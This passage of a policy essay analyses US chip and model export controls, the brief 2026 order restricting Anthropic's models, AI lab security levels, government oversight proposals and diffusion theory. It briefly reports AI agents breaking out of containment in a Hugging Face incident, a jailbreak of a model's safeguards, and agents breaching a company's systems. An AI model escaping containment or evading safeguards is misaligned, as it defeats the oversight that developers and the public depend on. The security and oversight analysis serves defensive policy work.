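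Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and downgraded dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. The announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026, noting that nobody had enforced it. The country caps therefore provide no evidence about whether such caps work.

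Policy on sales to China moved the other way. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the earlier limits. In April 2025 the government told the company it needed a licence for the H20 too. That summer it let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200 for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

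The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision to allow H200 sales into law on 15 January, with restrictions. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit, but only for exports from the US to users in China and Macau. Exports of the same chips to Chinese companies' data centres abroad still face a presumption of denial. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The exporter may also send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the US. This cap rises with US sales, so it is generous for a popular chip.

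BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that such sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. But Beijing required Chinese firms to get its approval before buying, and Graylin cites remarks from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that China had still bought no H200s by the spring of 2026. As a result, the looser US rule added few American chips to China's supply, at least at first.

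### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing controls on models instead of chips. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

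In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain in the letter why that risk had become urgent. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that consisted of asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Kessler later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

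Lutnick reversed the order in two stages. On 26 June he exempted a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement on Mythos 5. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols for these models. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, ending the order after eighteen days. He based this decision on a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to his statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

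Its legal basis was weak. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against exports for military intelligence use. That rule concerns particular countries, but he used it to cover every foreign person. He also had to treat a user's access to a model over the internet as an export. But in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had held that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

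Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the model. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this by comparing models with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet export rules do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the US as an export. Distilling a model is also laborious, so it is hard to see why giving access to one should count. The withdrawal did not settle the question, and foreign customers know that a later administration could send another such letter.

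In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) object mainly that the order damages trust. They note that the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised it as available without borders. They also object that a ban on foreigners locks out many of the engineers who build American models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. The second objection is a strong one against the order as Lutnick wrote it. The first is harder to weigh. Z.ai must have built its model before the order, so the order can have affected only how Z.ai sold it. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have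 come before June. Graylin says Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones, which explains the rise better than fear of export orders does.

### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

Five months later Commerce returned to hardware and closed the gap that had let Chinese developers rent American chips abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, so the term in the title does not refer to AI that surpasses people.

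Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply significant compute to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant compute as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a leading lab uses to train a model. BIS adds together data centres that work as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

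The design avoids the main legal weakness of the June order. BIS applied the licence requirement to the movement and use of chips, over which it has long had authority, instead of treating a customer's login as an export. Morrison Foerster still considers some of BIS's claims about existing data centres open to challenge.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also targets smuggling by requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it names as countries with a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies that report their shipments are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

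Two features of the rule may let compute through. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule could become strict or lenient without any change in its text. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. The same chips can often train a language model, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which use a customer is putting them to.

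### Why a narrow gap between models settles little

Chinese models are close behind American ones by the usual measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Graylin estimates that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the US was tightening its controls. He and Rosenwasser consider this strong evidence that denial has failed.

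The gap in compute is much wider. Rhodium expects installed compute in the US in 2027 to be six or seven times all the compute available to Chinese firms, unless Washington enforces its controls much more strictly. If compute were the only difference and efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, this gap would put Chinese models about a year behind. The measured lag is a quarter to a half of that.

Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing countries with companies. American data centres serve customers worldwide and do much besides AI research, so an American lab may have far less than seven times the compute of its closest Chinese competitor. Distillation and published research also let a follower skip many of the experiments a leader had to run. The measured lags also leave out the stronger models that American labs keep for internal use, which are the ones that would matter in an intelligence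 explosion.

A narrow gap between US and Chinese models is compatible with effective export controls, because Chinese labs might have drawn level or moved ahead without them. The gap shrank while the controls tightened, but this doesn't show that the controls did nothing, since for most of that time Chinese developers could rent overseas the chips they couldn't import. A narrow gap isn't evidence that the controls work, either. The gap would also be narrow if compute mattered less than supporters of the controls believe, or if Chinese labs had learned to manage without it.

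If AI progress has sped up, the gap has also narrowed less than it appears from the raw figures in months. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, a lag of two to three months represents as much progress as four to six months did at the old pace.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar labs that have different amounts of compute. If Chinese labs with more chips consistently outperformed equally skilled Chinese labs with fewer, the shortage would clearly be holding China back. It would also help to know how many users Chinese labs can serve and how many AI agents they can run for research, since even a distilled model needs chips to run.

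### Rhodium's scenarios and the date of the critical period

Rhodium's study compares two directions for American policy. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress act against smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. The table shows how many times larger the American installed base would be than the compute available to Chinese firms.

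| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement gives the US a clear advantage in 2027. China would have about 58% of the compute it would have under the transactional policy, assuming the American total is the same in both scenarios. Rhodium also writes that strict enforcement widens the gap in compute from 6x to 12x. On the same assumption, the back doors and the H200 licences together would account for about half of China's compute.

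In 2030, strict enforcement still looks better whether China's chip industry struggles or thrives. If the industry struggles, the gap is 17x under strict enforcement and 5x under the transactional policy. If it thrives, the gap is 5x under strict enforcement and 3x under the transactional policy. But this comparison assumes that US policy doesn't affect Chinese chipmaking, an assumption that critics of the controls reject.

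Strict controls could instead be the cause of China's success. Chinese firms that cannot get American chips would buy local ones, and the income and experience would help local chipmakers improve. Under the transactional policy, those firms would have kept using American compute. In that case, the right comparison is between strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth and the transactional policy with slow growth. Both give 5x in 2030, so strict enforcement has no advantage by then, though it still has one in 2027, at 12x against 7x.

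Whether strict enforcement is worthwhile therefore depends on when the critical period falls. For someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, it is worthwhile even if it eventually builds up China's chip industry. The gaps for the years between Rhodium's figures can be estimated by assuming that each gap shrinks by a constant percentage a year. On the path where controls cause Chinese success, the gap in 2029 would be about 6.7x with strict enforcement and 5.6x without. Most of the advantage of strict enforcement would have disappeared by then, and AI research might reach ten times today's pace that year if OpenAI fully automated it by March 2028. If the same rates continued into 2031, strict enforcement would leave the US worse off, with a gap of 3.7x instead of 4.5x. These estimates are illustrative, but they show how much a delay of two or three years in the explosion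 could change the case for controls.

Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls believe that the critical period is near. They also hope that controls will give American labs time for safety work, which likewise depends on the period being near.

*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Charles Wessner, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. It recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. A supporter of strict controls could accept the main finding, because under the explosion view a delay at the right time is enough. A delay of a year or two in China's best models matters much less to Graylin and Rosenwasser, who think national success depends on how widely and safely AI spreads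 through industry.

### Whether controls make China self-reliant

The central factual question is thus how strongly American policy affects Chinese chipmaking. Some evidence supports Graylin's argument that the effect is strong. Chinese developers already adapt new models to domestic chips and have trained some models on them, and Beijing has pushed leading labs to prepare their models for local hardware before release. Graylin also credits the chip shortage with some of the innovations that made DeepSeek's models so efficient. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, makes a commercial version of the argument. He thinks tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American compute, and he regards AI that improves itself as another step in normal development.

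China's reluctance to buy the H200 complicates both positions. Graylin and Rosenwasser take it as a sign that Beijing is not racing towards human-level AI at any cost, since a country in such a race would not refuse the better chip. But if Beijing steers its companies towards domestic chips even when they could buy American ones, selling more chips will not stop China from building its own industry. The controls may well have driven China to self-reliance, but it does not follow that relaxing them now would reverse that decision, or that tightening them would do much to reinforce it.

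The extreme assumption that strict controls turn certain failure of Chinese chipmaking into certain success is therefore unlikely. If fast growth has a 50% probability under the transactional policy and 80% under strict enforcement, the average gap in 2030 would be 4x and 7.4x respectively. On Rhodium's figures, even the strongest possible effect on Chinese chipmaking would only bring strict enforcement down to the level of the transactional policy by 2030.

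The self-reliance argument against strict controls must therefore rest on harms that the compute ratio leaves out, or on what happens after 2030. American chip companies and suppliers in allied countries lose revenue. China can also retaliate. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and American export controls can't change that. A successful Chinese chip industry could also sell complete AI systems, including chips, to the many countries that already use Chinese models. Graylin would limit controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, though he grants that broader controls might gain useful time if the two countries went to war.

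The transactional policy has a possible advantage that the table also leaves out. An American cloud company can cut off a customer's access to its chips, which a chipmaker can't do after selling them. If the US could see an intelligence explosion coming, it might rent compute to China for years and withdraw it at the decisive moment. This would only work if officials recognised the moment in time and were willing to risk a crisis with Beijing. Chinese labs would still keep any models they had already trained. Chinese leaders can also foresee a cut-off, which gives them reason to limit their dependence on rented compute from the start.

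Goujon and Reynolds think fear of retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably keep Washington from committing fully to either policy, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. Such a compromise could be worse than both. If the US threatens strict controls but leaves ways around them, China has a strong reason to build its own chips and can keep using American ones in the meantime. The closest case to this in Rhodium's table is the transactional policy with fast Chinese growth, which leaves the US with a gap of 3x, the smallest in the table. Rhodium considers blocking those workarounds a prerequisite for either policy, because a government cannot bargain over access that Chinese firms already have.

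## Securing computing centres and overseeing AI companies

A rival that trains its own models needs years of chip purchases, which export controls can delay, but one that steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would need the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) as well as its weights, but the architecture is harder to keep secret, and the thief might infer it from the weights.

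Stealing one model can cancel a lead that took years of compute to build, so people who hold the explosion view usually want security as well as chip controls. They also worry about the theft of research methods, because a stolen method helps a rival with every later model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It used this analysis to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

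| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
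| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

From SL4 upwards, defenders build the most important rules into hardware because they no longer trust software to enforce them. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

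The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are large. If a model fills three terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, copying it takes about 35 days, which gives guards time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

How tightly a company can limit a model's output depends on who is using the model. OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day come to roughly 40 terabytes of text, at about four bytes per token, or thirteen times the size of the weights in this example. A company serving the public on that scale can't set a tight limit on its total output, though it can spread the traffic over many sites. Research done by a model inside one data centre requires sending out much less data. The models that matter most in an intelligence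 explosion may therefore be easier to protect than the ones sold to the public.

The levels summarise expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the higher ones. Some believed SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

### Where companies stand in 2026

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, describes the leading companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. Anthropic has adopted some SL4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run, but it limits outgoing data with network controls rather than hardware. By RAND's definitions, a company at SL3 should not expect to stop a capable intelligence agency.

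SL3 may also protect less than it did when RAND defined it. According to Attack Surface AI, the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A criminal group with good AI tools may now be capable of attacks that only states could carry out in 2024. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, but they have to apply every fix because an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed.

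Companies' published plans do not go much further. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the safety practices of AI companies, finds that their policies provide for only SL3 or SL4, even for powerful future models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. He objects that the policy does not require Anthropic to meet that standard.

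The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from the leading labs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft design puts all development on a network with no outside connection. This network contains even more isolated "weight enclaves", where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. AI agents do their experiments outside the enclaves, so they never handle the weights directly. Large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

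Thiergart and colleagues are thinking mainly of a lab that is close to automating AI research. Such a lab would earn more from its models' internal research than from selling access to them, so it could better afford to cut the models off from the internet.

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Much of the work has to start well before then, because chipmakers need years to add security features and secure buildings take time to construct. If a lab waited until research was running at ten times today's pace, six months would be enough for what would now take five years of research.

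In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had put less effort into the physical security needed alongside it. Full automation could therefore arrive a year or two before the defences meant for it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was first author on RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to close this gap.

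A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a research method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, therefore proposes five separate security levels for research secrets. These rely mainly on compartmentalisation, so that few employees know a complete method. The top two levels could also require restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures interfere with the open discussion that produces new methods.

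### Breaches so far

Attack Surface AI recounts that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model, and then the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The group could use the model, but that gave it much less than having the weights would.

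In a case that became public in October 2026, the authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, which officials described as an attempt to capture talk about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI had found the device around 30 September and saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty.

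In the other case, a security startup called Cathedral used its AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how they got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

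None of these companies is publicly known to have lost a frontier model's weights in these incidents. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, since many national security experts told RAND that the great majority of attacks by well-resourced states never become public. The known cases involved an alleged insider, a contractor, outside software and simple mistakes, and a company that has trouble with these is unlikely to be ready for an attack by an intelligence agency.

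### What governments can see today

Security keeps rivals away from a lab's models, but the government needs oversight to find out what the lab has built. American oversight of the labs consists of two state laws, some voluntary federal testing and whatever the companies choose to publish.

The state laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, both from late 2025. Chan and colleagues list both among the reporting rules that either cover AI research inside companies poorly or do not specify what companies should measure. Their future is uncertain. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

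The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. It focuses on the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

President Trump added a second voluntary channel on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it before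 the public.

The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes. But ten days after he signed the final version, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for access to Anthropic's two best models.

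These arrangements help least with the danger that most concerns people who hold the explosion view. The order's test covers hacking, and a model can be excellent at AI research without being the best hacker. The 30 days are also tied to release. A developer may ask earlier whether a model qualifies, but is not required to. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. The public learned of that model because the company chose to publish a risk report.

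Such reports are more useful when outsiders check them. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument from February 2026 that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

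### What Chan and colleagues would add

The first proposal is standard reporting by AI companies to governments and outside auditors. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. The spending figures would help economists separate the effects of labour and computing when they estimate the returns to research effort. Companies would also report incidents involving their internal AI and explain how they decide to use it more widely.

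Outside auditors could go further and test models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently. Chan and colleagues compare this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and with the federal office that supervises national banks. They would apply the strictest rules only to companies whose AI is at the frontier of AI research or passes a set threshold. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support them.

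Some of the proposals would directly limit the pace of AI development. A government could make further development conditional on safety measures, or cap how much capabilities may rise in a given period. It could also work with data centre operators to prepare ways to pause particular research jobs. A cap needs a reliable measure of capability, and current measures are rough, as the wide range around METR's estimate for Anthropic shows. Pausing a particular job does not require such a measure, but inspectors would have to know what each job is for.

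Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to run some automated research in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. This would protect the weights from spies and make it harder for AI agents to break out, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. Thiergart and colleagues likewise expect defences against states to largely overlap with those against a misbehaving AI.

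The proposals differ greatly in how much they would slow a leading lab. Reporting takes staff time but barely slows research. An audit before internal use could delay a model for days or weeks, and a cap is meant to slow the lab down.

### How much delay a lead can buy

Oversight that slows a leading lab reduces the lead that chip controls and security are meant to preserve. A lab with a three-month lead can pause for at most three months before its rival catches up, unless something slows the rival too. During a pause, the time the rival needs to catch up equals the lead divided by the fraction of its normal pace at which the rival is working.

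| Rival's pace during the pause | Three-month lead lasts | Six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 24 months |

Under Rhodium's strict scenario for 2027, China would have about 58% of the compute it would have under the transactional policy. If its progress slowed in proportion, China would need just over five months to close a three-month lead. That probably overstates the effect, because progress depends on more than compute. The controls would also have to be in place well before the pause, since a rival keeps the chips it already has.

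A careful government would stop well short of these limits, because nobody knows the exact size of the lead. Labs in both countries may have unreleased models. If officials think the lead is three months but could be wrong by two, only one month of delay is safe.

A lead gives a developer no time to pause if a rival can steal its newest model, because the two are then level when the pause begins. AI Lab Watch argues for security on these grounds, saying that a developer whose research models are easy to steal cannot put safety first without being overtaken. But security also slows research. If strict security slowed it by 10%, to take an illustrative figure, it would use up 1.2 months of lead over a year. If a theft would wipe out a three-month lead, the security would save at least as much lead as it used up, on average, only if it lowered the chance of theft that year by at least 40 percentage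 points. The required reduction is much smaller if one also counts the danger of a hostile state or criminals having the model, or the chance that spies would come back for the next one.

Some delays don't reduce the research lead. During the 30-day review in the June order, a lab loses sales and customer feedback, but its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. A lab can also pause only its riskiest work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new monitoring tool. Other work could continue during the pause.

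A month's pause for safety research achieves more once capable AI can do much of the research, which is a reason to save the lead for the most dangerous period. But if a lab waits too long, the AI doing the research may be untrustworthy. Saving the lead therefore makes sense only if inspectors can recognise when the dangerous period starts, and they need the reporting described above to do so.

An American AI company's nearest competitor is often another American company. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would put it under pressure. A rule that binds all the leading American labs removes that disadvantage. It reduces the national lead over China but leaves the American companies in roughly the same order.

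### Objections to tighter security and oversight

A government could abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. Commerce's June 2026 order, which singled out Anthropic, shows that the worry is realistic. The NSA's classified test is open to similar abuse, because outsiders cannot check whether officials treat all developers alike.

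This is a good reason to prefer written thresholds and independent auditors to individual orders. It is a much weaker objection to reporting, which gives officials information but no veto. Leaving the labs alone carries a similar risk, because a company with secret access to far better AI than anyone else has could also threaten public institutions.

Early access also creates favourites, because a bank or security firm that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors gains a commercial advantage. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) cautions that trusted partners may in return have to disclose sensitive information and keep working with the government. The argument for early access is that hospitals and utilities need time to fix flaws before attackers have the same model. That justifies a head start for organisations that defend important systems, but the order sets no criteria for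 choosing them. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot.

Delay also harms everyone who would benefit from better AI. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so a pause could lead to deaths. The amount of harm depends on what happens outside the lab. If a new drug still needs years of trials, a three-month pause in AI research delays it by at most about three months. That loss is real, but small compared with a catastrophe the pause might prevent. If the pause prevents nothing, patients have waited for no reason, so a government needs evidence of danger before it imposes one.

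Finally, researchers object that strict security gets in the way of their work. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that were expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. An interface that lets researchers use a model without being able to copy it resolves part of the conflict. Attack Surface AI suggests starting with the riskiest internal models, so that companies can test stricter rules on a small scale. Security may also slow research less as AI takes over more of the work, because limits on travel and remote work do not affect AI agents that never leave the data centre.

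## Why slow diffusion would make adoption decisive

Chip controls, security and oversight all protect a lead of some months. If AI takes decades to change how a country works, those months matter little, and a country gains far more by speeding adoption. Suppose a new AI method takes one year to develop, one year to turn into a product, three years to win users and ten years to reorganise work around. A rival that starts three months late but reorganises in eight years instead of ten still finishes 21 months ahead. Doing the research ten times faster would save the leader less than 11 months of the 15 years.

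These figures are invented, but they show that the case for adoption holds only if the later stages are slow, some countries are better at them than others, and much better AI cannot skip them. People who expect an intelligence explosion dispute the last condition.

### Ding's theory of rising powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why industrial revolutions let some countries overtake others. The usual answer is the leading-sector theory, which historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised, according to an IMF review of the book (2024). In that theory, a country rises by dominating the most important new industry and earning near-monopoly profits from it. A government that accepts the theory will guard its inventions and back its best scientists.

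Ding thinks the advantage comes later and from more industries. A general-purpose technology raises productivity only after a long delay, but then it does so across the economy. The country that spreads it furthest gains the most, even if another country invented it. Ding attributes the differences between countries mainly to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that give many people the engineering skills a technology needs. These skills matter because adapting a technology to thousands of firms takes many competent engineers, even though a few brilliant scientists may be enough to invent it.

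Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses these cases. In the first industrial revolution, Britain mechanised many industries. Its trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and its mechanics' institutes held evening lectures. This fits Ding's theory but does little to refute the other theory, because Britain also dominated the new cotton industry.

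The Second Industrial Revolution, in the late nineteenth century, is a better test of the theories. Germany had the most celebrated chemists and led the chemical industry, but it was the US that overtook Britain. American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another and used basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did.

In the third case, Japan did not overtake the US, even though Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new sectors in the 1980s. The leading-sector theory predicts that it would have. Computers spread faster and further through the American economy, where universities had made computer science a standard degree, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding also compares many countries statistically to test whether those with broader training in software engineering made more use of computers.

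### What three revolutions can show about AI

Three cases is a small sample, and only the last two clearly favour one theory over the other. If a coin toss decided which theory each of those two supported, there would be a one in four chance that both supported Ding's theory.

Other explanations also fit. Kang, one of the reviewers, argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and lost three decades because it failed to reform. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's total output reached 71% of America's and its output per person about 85%, so the challenge was real. This answers the point about population, but the lack of reform could still have held Japan back whether or not its firms used computers well.

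Drezner objects that we recognise general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, so the theory does little to help a government choose what to support. This is less of a problem for AI than for earlier technologies, since programmers, lawyers and doctors already use the same models. His other objection is harder to answer. If the effects take decades to appear, a politician who pays for training today will be out of office before anyone can tell whether it worked.

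The larger difficulty with the historical cases is that no earlier technology could do an engineer's job. In Ding's theory, diffusion is limited mainly by the supply of skilled people, but AI that can install and adapt software might supply the skill itself. Wei and Solingen raise a similar point, asking whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate. The cases also concern economic leadership, which changes hands over decades, so they are of little help in judging a military advantage that a country might use within months. They are good evidence that inventing a technology first doesn't secure economic leadership, but much weaker evidence about a technology that can help spread itself.

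One can accept Ding's theory without believing that the US is behind. In his book, Ding judged that the US was better placed than China to build the skills AI needs, since China lagged in software engineering and in companies' use of computing. In his reply to the reviewers, he suggests that governments might neglect diffusion anyway because its benefits are spread across the whole economy, while support for one leading industry has a few obvious winners, who can lobby for it.

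### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the older pattern because they think each of their four stages has its own speed limit. The table extends an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, and its measures come from slides Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example from law | Measure of progress | What limits the speed |
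|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A lab trains a better language model | Benchmarks | Ideas, compute and experiments |
| Innovation | A company builds a legal research tool with it | Studies of how much the tool helps users | Learning from real use, where errors are costly |
| Adoption | A lawyer starts to use the tool | Surveys | How fast people learn and change habits |
| Diffusion | Firms and courts change their fees, staffing and rules | Economic statistics | Agreement among many people and organisations |

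A breakthrough in the first row does little for the last, because training a better model doesn't settle a dispute about court rules. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone involved can see how damaging the delay is.

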